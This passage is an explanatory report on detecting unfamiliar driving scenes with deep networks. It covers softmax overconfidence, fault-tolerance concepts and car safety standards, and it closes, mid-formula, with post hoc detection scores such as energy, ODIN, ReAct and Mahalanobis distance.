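# Fault-tolerant deep networks for detecting unrecognisable driving situations

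## What makes a driving situation unrecognisable to a network?

A self-driving car perceives the road using deep networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of internal numbers that engineers fit to labelled examples. The networks work well enough on scenes that resemble those examples for taxis to carry passengers without a driver. On other scenes, they still produce output in the usual format, with nothing to mark it as a guess. Research on fault-tolerant perception aims to develop networks, or components attached to them, that signal when an input is beyond the network's competence, early enough for the car to slow down, ask for help or stop. The term "fault tolerance" comes from computer engineering, where redundant parts and error checks keep a machine working after something in it has broken. An unfamiliar scene does not break anything in the machine, so how much of that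 engineering applies is an open question.

The problem grows with the number of cars in service. In August 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. More training data helps but cannot cover everything. *AD4AD* (2026), a comparison of eight anomaly-detection methods on road images, describes the space of possible road hazards as "virtually unbounded".

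### From pixels to a confident label

A perception network turns camera, lidar (laser-ranging) or radar data into a description of the scene. Some networks perform semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel a class such as road, car or person. Others detect objects. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector's usual output as a box that locates the object in the image, a class label and a confidence score. The software drops boxes whose score falls below a set threshold. A detector can therefore fail on an unfamiliar object by giving its box the wrong label or by leaving it without a box.

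The developers fix the list of classes before training. Most segmentation networks for street scenes train on the 19 evaluation classes of Cityscapes, a public collection of street images. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a network cannot assign an object to "none of the known categories". It has to label a stuffed toy lying in the lane as road, car, person or one of the other sixteen classes. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner) calls this the closed-set setting, in contrast to open-set methods, which can label an object as unknown.

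The confidence attached to the label comes from a function called softmax. For each class i, the network's last layer produces a raw score zᵢ, the logit. Softmax converts the logits of all n classes into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Softmax probabilities always add up to one across the known classes, so none is left for anything else. They depend only on the differences between the logits. Suppose that a network with three classes gives a pedestrian the logits 6 for person, 3 for car and 0 for road. Softmax turns these into 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. If the network gives a bear −10, −13 and −16, which are low scores for every class, the differences are the same, so softmax still assigns 95% to person.

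Softmax gives every class the same probability when the logits are equal, but its outputs are rarely that even because the exponential function magnifies small differences between logits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and obtained an average top probability of 91%.

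In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of networks is overconfident on inputs far from the training data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function within each. When almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays in one region. From there the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the factor, and the top probability approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have a maximum. They also show that the overconfidence comes from the architecture rather than from classification in general, since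 a design whose output depends on the distance to stored reference points gives nearly equal probabilities far from its training data.

### The fooling images and the Li project

Researchers observed this behaviour before it was proved. In December 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) published *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which presented images that mean nothing to a human viewer but that leading networks classified as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. They mainly tested AlexNet, a well-known classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used an evolutionary search, which altered images at random and kept the version that scored highest for each class. When the search altered individual pixels, the median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes still yielded an image at 99% or more. When it used regular patterns instead,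 the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. Some of the images contained a feature of their class, such as the red stitching of a baseball on a white background.

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier's boundaries between classes divide up the entire space of possible images, most of which is far from any training example. An image can therefore lie well inside the region classified as "baseball" and still be far from every photograph of one. They tried retraining with an extra class for fooling images. Fifteen rounds did not help with digits, but with photographs one round cut the median confidence of new fooling images from 88% to 12%. They found these images by deliberate search, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often a car's camera would capture one in ordinary driving. They mention driverless cars only as a possible target for people who exploit the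 weakness on purpose.

Driving was a more direct motive for the computer scientist Fuxin Li. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, describes its $121,642 grant to Li, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, in *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*. Li proposed to measure how far a new input lies from the region of input space where the trained network is effective, and to use that distance to keep a robot from manoeuvres based on false perceptions. By the time of Marquart (2017), in *Making Deep Learning More Robust*, Li had moved to Oregon State University and was describing the goal as a more "self-aware" network. The article gives two driving examples, a deer that jumps into the road and the Tesla crash of May 2016, in which the system failed on a truck under too much light. The early results were for images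 with deliberately altered pixels, of which the team's detector caught 90% with fewer than 10% false alarms. These results are encouraging for tampered images but are little evidence that the detector would work on unusual driving situations.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar situation

The deer and the brightly lit truck also pose different problems. A deer belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, so no label on the list can be right, a problem called semantic novelty. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) includes examples such as a bear in a residential street and a person crossing with a wheeled walking frame. Example images in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) show that closed-set networks still miss unknown obstacles. Class boundaries can be unclear, though.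 Chan and colleagues ask whether a van or a rickshaw counts as a car, and therefore test the detection of any obstacle on the road, known or unknown, as well as the detection of objects without a class.

Covariate shift is a change in how known things look to the sensor. A truck in glaring light may look unfamiliar, even though the network has learned the correct label for it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the standard example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then runs at night. According to *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020), the makers of Cityscapes filmed by day and in good weather, so networks trained on it are prone to this problem. Low sun, fog and a leaf on the windscreen have similar effects, though the network often copes with them.

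Known objects can also appear in a new combination. Breitenstein and colleagues mention a tree that a storm has thrown across a city street and a demonstration that fills the road, while *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) lists people on a billboard. A network can correctly label every pixel of the billboard as "person" and still mislead the software that plans the car's path. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) argue in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that whether such a scene is unfamiliar depends on the network. A network that relies on where things usually stand may classify a tree on the road as an unknown object, while one that doesn't use location would still recognise the tree. For this reason, they criticise catalogues of difficult scenes. Breitenstein and colleagues' list includes a rush-hour traffic jam, yet the automated systems of BMW and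 Daimler that let the driver look away operate only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues instead define a corner case as an input to which the training data gives a probability close to zero. On that definition, a scene stops being a corner case once developers add enough examples of it to the training data.

The last kind concerns the car's stated limits. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to work. It now has legal weight. UN News (2026) reported a global regulation that requires automated cars to drive at least as well as a competent human, and a draft of the international rules, summarised by the law firm Sidley, obliges manufacturers to describe the ODD by geographic limits, road type and speed limit, weather and light, and other road users. The limits change as a system develops. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver*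 (2025) listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions its cars handled, while work on snowier winters continued. On a street under deep snow, a network might label every pixel correctly, but the car would still be outside the ODD of a service designed for dry roads. An operator can also withdraw its cars when conditions become too difficult for them. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported such a case in November 2026, when several cars could not get through flooded streets.

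### Out-of-distribution, model scope and runtime monitors

Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the same distribution as the training data, and in-distribution if it does. OOD covers semantic novelty, covariate shift and often deliberate tampering. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show how hard the definition is to apply in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. These figures do not show at which step the images become OOD. At the first step the network still labelled 80% of the images correctly, so an alarm on every image would mostly have rejected correct labels.

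Guérin and colleagues therefore prefer a second concept, the model scope. Write f(x) for the network's output on input x and Ω(x) for the correct answer. The model scope is then the set

D = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

that is, all inputs on which this particular network is right. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes. A network may handle some OOD inputs correctly, and it may fail on inputs that closely resemble its training data. For objects of no known class the two concepts agree in one direction, since the network cannot be right about them. Developers can check the model scope on test images with known answers, but on the road nobody supplies Ω(x) while the car is moving.

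The ODD also differs from the training data. For aircraft landing, Dario and colleagues compared a public training set of 12,212 synthetic runway images with the range of positions and angles in their ODD. Only 64% of the images fell inside that range.

A runtime monitor checks a network in operation and rejects inputs or outputs that fail its checks. Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check. An ODD monitor applies fixed rules, often to data from other sensors, such as the aircraft's position. An OOD monitor, in their strict sense, checks only the input. Theirs compares four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, with the range in the training images. A model-scope monitor checks the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce) or its outputs for signs that the result is wrong. In this scheme, most methods that researchers call OOD detectors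 are model-scope monitors. Researchers still use the name OOD detector partly because they have tended to test these methods on how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Three measures recur in the literature. The example below illustrates them with ten road images and invented scores, where a higher score means a less familiar image.

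| Rank | Image | Score | Unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bear in a residential street | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | Road with hard shadows | 0.90 | no |
| 3 | Sleigh in the lane | 0.80 | yes |
| 4 | Crowded crossing | 0.65 | no |
| 5 | Truck at close range | 0.60 | no |
| 6 | Tree stump far ahead | 0.55 | yes |
| 7 | Cyclist | 0.40 | no |
| 8 | Parked cars | 0.30 | no |
| 9 | Bus at a stop | 0.20 | no |
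| 10 | Empty road | 0.10 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. Three unfamiliar and seven familiar images make 21 pairs. The bear scores higher than all seven familiar images, the sleigh higher than six and the stump higher than four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

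Average precision (AP) summarises how many of the alarms are correct. At each unfamiliar image in the list, precision is the share of images from the top down to that one that are unfamiliar. It is 1/1 at the bear, 2/3 at the sleigh and 3/6 at the stump, and AP is the average of the three, 0.72. Some papers report nearly the same quantity as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR or AuPRC).

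FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the true cases. With only three unfamiliar images, catching 95% means catching all three, so the threshold has to drop to 0.55. At that threshold, three of the seven familiar images also trigger an alarm, so FPR95 is 3/7, or 43%.

Unlike AUROC and FPR95, AP depends on how rare unfamiliar things are. If each familiar image in the table were replaced with a hundred that have the same score, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but AP would fall from 0.72 to 0.34, because the few true alarms would be among hundreds of false ones. The imbalance is extreme in segmentation benchmarks, which score every pixel separately. In Chan and colleagues' set of road obstacles, the obstacles fill 0.12% of all pixels, or about 0.3% of those that count towards the result. They chose the precision-recall area as their main pixel measure because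 it emphasises the rare class.

Papers differ in which cases they count as positive when calculating FPR95. Chan and colleagues count the anomaly as positive, so their FPR95 is a rate of false alarms, as in the example above. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count the familiar image as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. In the table, the detector would have to accept all seven familiar images, including the hard shadows at 0.90, and would therefore also accept the sleigh and the stump. The same ten scores would then give an FPR95 of 67% instead of 43%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

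## Is an unfamiliar input a fault?

To design a fault-tolerant system, engineers list the faults that may occur, add checks to detect them, and estimate the remaining risk. Carmakers can reuse much of this method if an unfamiliar scene counts as a fault, but otherwise they need a different one. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined the terms that later work on this question builds on.

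### Fault, error and failure

Their definitions start from the service a system delivers to its user, which may be a person or another machine. A failure occurs when the service departs from what the system is for. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is whatever people judge to have caused the error. A fault can stay dormant for years until a particular input, called its activation pattern, makes it produce an error. Many errors do no harm, for example when the program overwrites a wrong value before using it. If an error reaches a component's output, the component has failed, and that failure is a fault for the system around it.

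Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight properties, such as whether a fault comes from inside or outside the system and whether people caused it. They consider 31 of the 256 conceivable combinations likely and group these into three partly overlapping classes. Development faults enter the system while people specify, design or build it. Physical faults affect the hardware. Interaction faults come from the system's surroundings during use, such as a technician's wrong setting or a cosmic ray, which is also a physical fault because it disturbs the hardware. An outside fault usually does harm only if the system already has what they call a vulnerability, a weakness such as missing shielding that lets the fault in.

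### A flipped bit and an overturned lorry

Suppose a car uses a neural network to draw boxes around road users and send those boxes to the software that plans the car's path. In one case, a cosmic ray flips a bit in the memory that stores the network's weights (the numbers set during training), and the network misses a pedestrian. In the other, the hardware is sound, but a lorry is lying on its side across the lane and the network has no class for overturned lorries.

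| Stage | Flipped bit | Overturned lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A cosmic ray changes one stored weight | The class list and training images leave out lorries on their side |
| Activation | The network uses the weight on an image of a pedestrian | The lorry comes into the camera's view |
| Error | Wrong activations push the pedestrian's score below the threshold | The activations follow correctly from the weights, but the lorry's roof scores as background |
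| Failure of the network | No box for the pedestrian | No box for the lorry |
| Effect on the car | The planning software treats the lane as free | The planning software treats the lane as free |

The two chains differ only at the start. From the missing box onwards they are the same, and the planning software cannot distinguish them. The flipped bit changes a number that used to be right, so a comparison with a stored copy would reveal it. In the lorry's case, the same comparison would find no change, because every number is as the developers left it.

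The table treats the gap in the training as the fault. The gap has been dormant since the developers released the network, and the lorry is only its activation pattern. The definitions also allow an engineer to call the lorry an interaction fault and the gap a vulnerability. Either way, the lorry does not cause an error by itself. A network trained on images of wrecks might handle it well. Even this network might happen to draw a box around the lorry and label it a bus, in which case the car would still brake.

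Unfamiliar input can also be a symptom of an ordinary fault. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* lists hardware and software faults among the causes of covariate shift. Its examples include a camera that produces blurred images, a worn sensor mounting that vibrates, and a program that uses Celsius in a system designed for Fahrenheit. A monitor that checks only the input might detect the blurred image but would miss the flipped weight, because the image of the pedestrian is normal.

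### How the car standards divide the ground

The car industry's safety standards separate hazards by whether the system is working as its designers intended. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it is malfunctioning. It therefore covers the flipped bit but not the overturned lorry.

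The lorry falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), often shortened to SOTIF. The standard deals with functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification of what the vehicle or its parts should do, or limits on how well they do it. It has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. Once engineers have recorded an overturned lorry as a hazard, it becomes a known scenario that they can test for.

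The introduction to ISO's 2021 draft of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, accepts that such gaps, which it calls functional insufficiencies, could be interpreted as systematic faults, meaning faults built into the design. The draft gives them a separate standard because the remedies differ, since ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. The draft's "triggering condition", a feature of the scene that sets off the hazardous behaviour, is a close counterpart to the activation pattern. A table in the draft assigns the influence of a car's surroundings, including weather and electromagnetic interference, to both standards.

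A third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), deals specifically with AI. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. It applies both to AI that performs a vehicle function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it covers a runtime monitor that is itself a neural network.

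The three documents treat runtime monitoring differently. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020), by two car-industry engineers, describes the approach of ISO 26262. Under this standard, engineers add a "safety mechanism" when design measures cannot lower a risk far enough. They list the faults that could lead to the unwanted failure, design a diagnostic check for each, and decide how the system should react. They then measure the diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that the checks detect.

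ISO 21448's guidance for the period after a car's release includes field monitoring, in which the manufacturer looks for hazardous incidents among cars on the road. This can alert developers to the overturned lorry, but it doesn't help the first car that meets it. The headings of the 2022 edition also include restricting a function and handing over authority as ways to reduce risk. Either measure needs a monitor to detect when to use it.

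ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, has a clause on measures during operation, with headings for technical safety measures, field data and retraining. An annex in the 2024 draft has sections on out-of-distribution data, uncertainty estimates and monitoring of the environment. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance without setting requirements. In the published introduction, ISO explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements. Each project has to build its own argument that its AI is safe, so the manufacturer has to justify how many unfamiliar inputs a monitor should catch.

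ISO is revising all three documents. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains current while members vote on a draft of its successor. The twelve-week ballot on *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* opened on 14 October 2026. ISO began studying a working draft of the next ISO 21448 in July 2026. It also plans to go beyond ISO/PAS 8800, which ranks below a full international standard, with a series of full standards on hazards due to "AI errors". *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which ISO registered in October 2026, will define the terms for that series.

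### Monitors sorted by threat

Dario and colleagues call runtime monitors "fault-tolerance mechanisms" and use them against both faults and unfamiliar inputs, which the standards treat separately. Other machines have long used such monitors, which check measurements against safety rules written by experts. This approach is hard to apply to camera perception because the monitor would need a second source for what the camera sees, and there is no straightforward alternative to a deep network for that task. Rules about the network's internals are just as hard to write, since an engineer cannot say which value of a single activation would be dangerous. Developers therefore let the monitor learn normal operation from data.

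A monitor of this kind receives images and activations, while the fault classes of Avižienis and colleagues describe causes. To connect the two, Dario and colleagues introduce the "data threat", an input that could make the network fail. A threat is the trace that a fault leaves among the possible inputs. The match is inexact, because the network may handle a threatening input correctly and some faults, such as the flipped weight, may leave no trace in the input. The scheme has three kinds of threat, each with its own monitor. The examples in the table below are this report's additions, and the traffic sign comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.

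| Threat | Likely fault behind it | Monitor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input outside the ODD | Interaction fault | ODD monitor, which applies fixed rules | A Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for Europe |
| Input inside the ODD but unlike the training data | Development fault, such as incomplete training data | OOD monitor, which checks only the input | The overturned lorry |
| Familiar input that the network gets wrong | Development or physical fault, or subtle tampering | Model-scope monitor, which checks activations and outputs | The pedestrian missed after the bit flip |

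Dario and colleagues run the monitors in the order shown in the table. The ODD and OOD monitors can reject an image before the network processes it, while the model-scope monitor can run only after the network has done at least part of its computation. Engineers can verify and certify the rules of an ODD monitor more easily than they can the other two monitors, which learn from data.

Most so-called OOD detectors count as model-scope monitors because they check the network's activations, which depend on both the image and how the network has processed it. Strange activations may mean that the scene is new or that the network has misread a familiar one, and the alarm alone does not show which. Dario and colleagues therefore want developers to judge every such method by whether it catches wrong outputs, regardless of where the image came from.

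These methods can be sorted into four families. The first compares the network's activations with those recorded when it was right. The second uses the network's own confidence, such as the top softmax probability. The third estimates the network's uncertainty separately, for example by comparing the answers of several networks. The fourth looks for inconsistent outputs, such as an object that vanishes briefly and comes back.

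The overturned lorry shows a weakness in the scheme. The OOD monitor in the runway experiment checks only four simple properties of an image, such as brightness, and a lorry on its side in ordinary daylight could easily pass all four checks. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that detecting new content takes a method complex enough to interpret the image. That method would probably be another deep network with gaps in its own training, and an alarm from its activations would be ambiguous in the way they want to avoid. The lorry may then be left to the model-scope monitor, which they accept can catch such inputs when the main network fails on them.

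The threats are also harder to separate in real data than in the scheme. The scheme places all training data inside the ODD, so Dario and colleagues had to discard the runway images outside it before training. A carmaker whose training set includes scenes from outside its ODD would also have to decide whether to discard them, and might prefer to keep those that help the network.

### What carries over from fault tolerance

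The case for treating novelty as a fault is strongest at the level of the whole car. By the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, a missing bounding box is a failure of the network and therefore a fault for the car, whatever caused it. Aravantinos and Schlicht, working from ISO 26262 practice, similarly propose listing a network's faults by their effect, such as "pedestrian missed" or "car mistaken for a pedestrian", with allowed margins for errors in position or direction. Such a list applies whether a cosmic ray or an unusual scene caused the error, and it would also apply to a detector with hand-written rules, which could make the same mistakes.

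Uncertainty estimates then take the place of a hardware diagnostic. The estimate is a continuous number, but the car's software needs a yes-or-no signal, so engineers set a threshold and treat anything above it as a detected fault. Aravantinos and Schlicht add that nobody can make a neural network safe in isolation, because safety is a property of the whole vehicle. Detecting a fault helps only if the rest of the car responds suitably.

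Containment, the step after detection, also applies to unfamiliar inputs. Avižienis and colleagues separate signalled failures, which come with a warning to the user, from unsignalled ones. Without a monitor, the network's failure to detect the lorry is unsignalled, and the planning software steers the car into a lane it treats as free. If a monitor attaches a warning to the same output, the software can treat the lane as unknown, so the network's failure need not cause the car to fail.

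Recovery techniques apply only partly to unfamiliar inputs. Rollback, a standard technique, returns a system to a state saved before the error. After a bit flip, the computer can reload the weights from a clean copy, process the image again and find the pedestrian. If it did the same with the lorry, the network would still draw no box around it, because no earlier state of the network recognised the lorry.

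Rollforward, which moves the system to a new state without detected errors, is still possible. A car does not have to identify what is in front of it to slow down and stop in time. Avižienis and colleagues describe degraded modes of service that range from small reductions to safe shutdown, and a cautious stop fits that description. The objection is therefore right that the network has no correct state to restore, but this does not rule out recovery for the car. The developers can remove the gap later with new training images, although Avižienis and colleagues would class that as maintenance because it needs help from outside the system.

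### Specifications and failure rates

A further objection is that the network violated no specification when it failed to detect the lorry. If the developers specified a detector for pedestrians, cyclists and upright vehicles, the network did what they asked. But Avižienis and colleagues define failure by the system's purpose, not its specification. A service can therefore meet its specification and still fail its users, as when a car hits a lorry. The fault is then in the specification, which left something out of its description of the environment.

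Avižienis and colleagues note that people may recognise a specification fault only after the failure, from its consequences, and that they may disagree about whether a failure has occurred. A runtime monitor has to detect the fault before the failure. For stored data, it can use a checksum, a short number computed from the data that normally changes if a bit flips. This works regardless of what the data mean. A street scene has no such reference. The monitor would need the correct description of the scene to be sure that the network's description is wrong, so it can only look for signs that usually accompany mistakes.

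The hardest part to transfer is the arithmetic. Suppose that faults occur at a rate λ per hour of driving and that a monitor detects a share c of them. Undetected faults then occur at the rate

λ(1 − c).

If one fault occurs every 10,000 hours and diagnostic coverage is 99%, one fault per million hours goes undetected. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that engineers can estimate λ for random hardware failures by running the hardware for a long time and counting the failures. Ordinary software fails systematically, which means the same input and internal state produce the same failure every time. Counting these failures makes little sense, because engineers should fix each one they find.

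ISO 26262 therefore prescribes procedures for software instead of failure rates. For its lowest risk level, A, it highly recommends measuring whether the tests have run every statement in the program. For its highest, D, it recommends a stricter measure, which also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. These measures reveal little about a neural network, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights and processing a single image can run nearly all of its code.

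Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest that network failures are random in a practical sense. If a pedestrian in an image moves slightly to one side, the network may stop detecting them, and nobody can predict which small shifts will cause this. They argue that hardware failures are similar, because two runs that look identical always differ in some detail that engineers cannot observe. In both cases, engineers lack the knowledge to predict the outcome and have to reason with probabilities.

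The argument fits the pedestrian case better than the lorry case. A network that loses a familiar pedestrian in one frame may find them in the next, much as a passing hardware disturbance disappears. A network that has never learned about overturned lorries may miss the lorry in every frame as the car approaches. This is closer to what Avižienis and colleagues call a solid fault, which engineers can reproduce at will. The rate λ for such faults depends on where and when the car drives. A fleet operator could count incidents of every kind, but each retraining changes the network's scope and therefore the rate.

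The remaining quantity is the coverage c. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that there are no correct values to check an uncertainty estimate against. If two classifiers recognise the same pedestrian with different uncertainties, no measurement shows which uncertainty is right. Running a network again on the same image does not help, because it returns the same answer. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider it more promising to apply a threshold to the estimate, without settling what the number means, and count how many known mistakes in a test set the monitor detects.

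A monitor's coverage, the share of the network's mistakes that it detects, is measured on a test set and is reliable only for a similar mix of mistakes. Suppose that a monitor detects 95% of the network's mistakes in fog but only 40% of its mistakes on unknown objects. On a test set with 900 mistakes in fog and 100 on unknown objects, its coverage is 89.5%. If the two kinds are equally common on the road, its coverage falls to 67.5%. Avižienis and colleagues call this a lack of fault assumption coverage, because the faults that occur differ from those the engineers assumed. Hardware engineers face the same problem, but they have long experience of how chips break. A test set of unfamiliar scenes contains only the situations that its makers thought of or happened to record.

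## How can a trained network's own signals reveal unfamiliar input?

Developers can set up some detectors using only familiar images, so they do not have to predict what the car will fail to recognise. These methods, called post hoc, compute a score from numbers a trained network already produces, without changing its weights. Kim and Yoon (2026) note in *MahaVar* that retraining a network for every new setting is often impractical, which makes these methods attractive.

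The numbers used to detect unfamiliar input mostly come from the end of the network. For an input x, the penultimate layer produces a list of activations h(x), often called the input's features. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer multiplies the features by weights and adds a constant for each class to produce the logits. Some scores use the logits, and others compare the features with those of the training images. By convention, a higher score means a more familiar input. Most of the papers follow Liang and colleagues in counting familiar images as the positive class for FPR95.

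### Softmax, energy and ODIN

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability,

S(x) = max pᵢ,

which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline for other methods to beat. It needs no stored data and almost no extra computation. They warned that the probability is misleading in isolation, but the score can still be useful if familiar images get slightly higher values. *Outside the Box* (2019) shows how small the difference can be. A network that had learned three classes of clothing gave most images of a fourth class a probability near zero for at least one of the three, just as it did for familiar images. The experiments therefore used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99.

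The overlap arises partly because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The same effect let a network classify a bear as a person with 95% confidence. In the table below, each logit in the second row is five lower than the one above it, but softmax gives both rows the same top probability.

| Logits | Top softmax probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8.0 |
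| 3, −3, −4 | 0.997 | 3.0 |

The last column shows the energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by:

S(x) = log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)].

The energy is the negative of the energy score, so familiar inputs should have low energy. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the score is close to that logit. The logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. This subtraction cancels any amount common to all the logits, but the energy score retains that amount.

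Liu and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of top probability reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. AUROC rose by only one point on average and fell on two of the six sets.

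The theoretical case for energy is weaker than these results make it seem. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the logit of the correct class and so lowers the energy of inputs like the training images. But the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if the same number is added to every logit. Training therefore does not directly control this shared offset, which changes the energy but not the softmax. Unfamiliar inputs may well have a lower offset, but developers need to check this for each network.

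ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps the top softmax probability but makes two changes. It first divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature:

pᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)].

At T = 1, the logits (8, 2, 1) and (12, 2, 1) give top probabilities of 0.997 and 0.9999, which are hard to tell apart. At T = 10, they give 0.49 and 0.59. A high temperature therefore makes differences in the top class's lead over the others easier to see. It does not recover an offset common to all the logits. Subtracting 5 from each logit in (8, 2, 1) gives (3, −3, −4), which has the same probabilities at any temperature.

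ODIN then changes every pixel by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the top probability:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max pᵢ(x; T)).

The gradient ∇ₓ gives, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the probability. The network processes the altered image x′, and its new top probability is the score. The change tends to raise the probability more for familiar images, which widens the gap between their scores and those of unfamiliar ones. The method needs a backward pass to find the gradient and a second forward pass, which is a drawback for a car that has to process many images per second.

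The choice of ε is a bigger problem. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) explains that the original method chose ε by testing 21 values on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, and repeated the search for each unfamiliar dataset. A carmaker cannot do this for objects it has not thought of. *Generalized ODIN* changes the search to use only familiar images.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, compared ODIN with the plain softmax score on four networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tuned ODIN once and used the same settings for all four. When the unfamiliar images were other photographs, ODIN's AUROC was about one to two points higher on every network. When they were house numbers, plain softmax did better on three of the four. On images of random noise, both scores reached an AUROC of at least 84% on three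 networks, but on the fourth, VGG16, softmax fell to 33% and ODIN to 6%. An AUROC of 6% means that noise almost always scored as more familiar than real photographs, a failure that tests on the other three networks would not have revealed.

### Capping large activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, traced some of the overconfidence to the penultimate layer. They ran familiar and unfamiliar photographs through a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. For familiar photographs, the average activation was nearly the same in every unit. For unfamiliar ones, it varied much more and peaked sharply in a few units. A few large activations can raise a logit even if the other features fit the class poorly.

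ReAct limits each activation to a maximum c before the last layer computes the logits:

h′ⱼ = min(hⱼ, c).

Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 and a weight of 2 towards the class "car". Capping the activation at 1 reduces the unit's contribution to the "car" logit from 10 to 2. Developers can then apply softmax, ODIN or energy to the new logits. Sun and colleagues mostly used energy and set the cap, c, so that 90% of the activations on familiar images fell below it. On four sets of unfamiliar photographs, the cap reduced the average FPR95 from 58% to 31%.

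Setting the cap too low makes detection worse than using no cap. FPR95 was 45% with the cap at the 99th percentile but 75% at the 65th, because the low cap also removed much of the information in familiar images. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise, so they needed no real unfamiliar photographs. Capping at the 90th percentile lowered the network's accuracy on familiar images from 75.1% to 73.8%. Developers can avoid this loss by taking the label from the original activations and using the capped ones only for the score.

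ReAct relies on unfamiliar inputs producing unusually large activations, so it does little for an input whose activations all stay below its cap. In the original tests, it lowered FPR95 by 35 points on photographs of plants and animals but by only 6 on close-up textures.

### Distance to the training data

The Mahalanobis score compares an input's features with the average features of each class. For every class c, developers compute the mean μ_c of the features of its training images. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary within classes and which of them vary together. The squared distance from an input to class c is

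d_c(x) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

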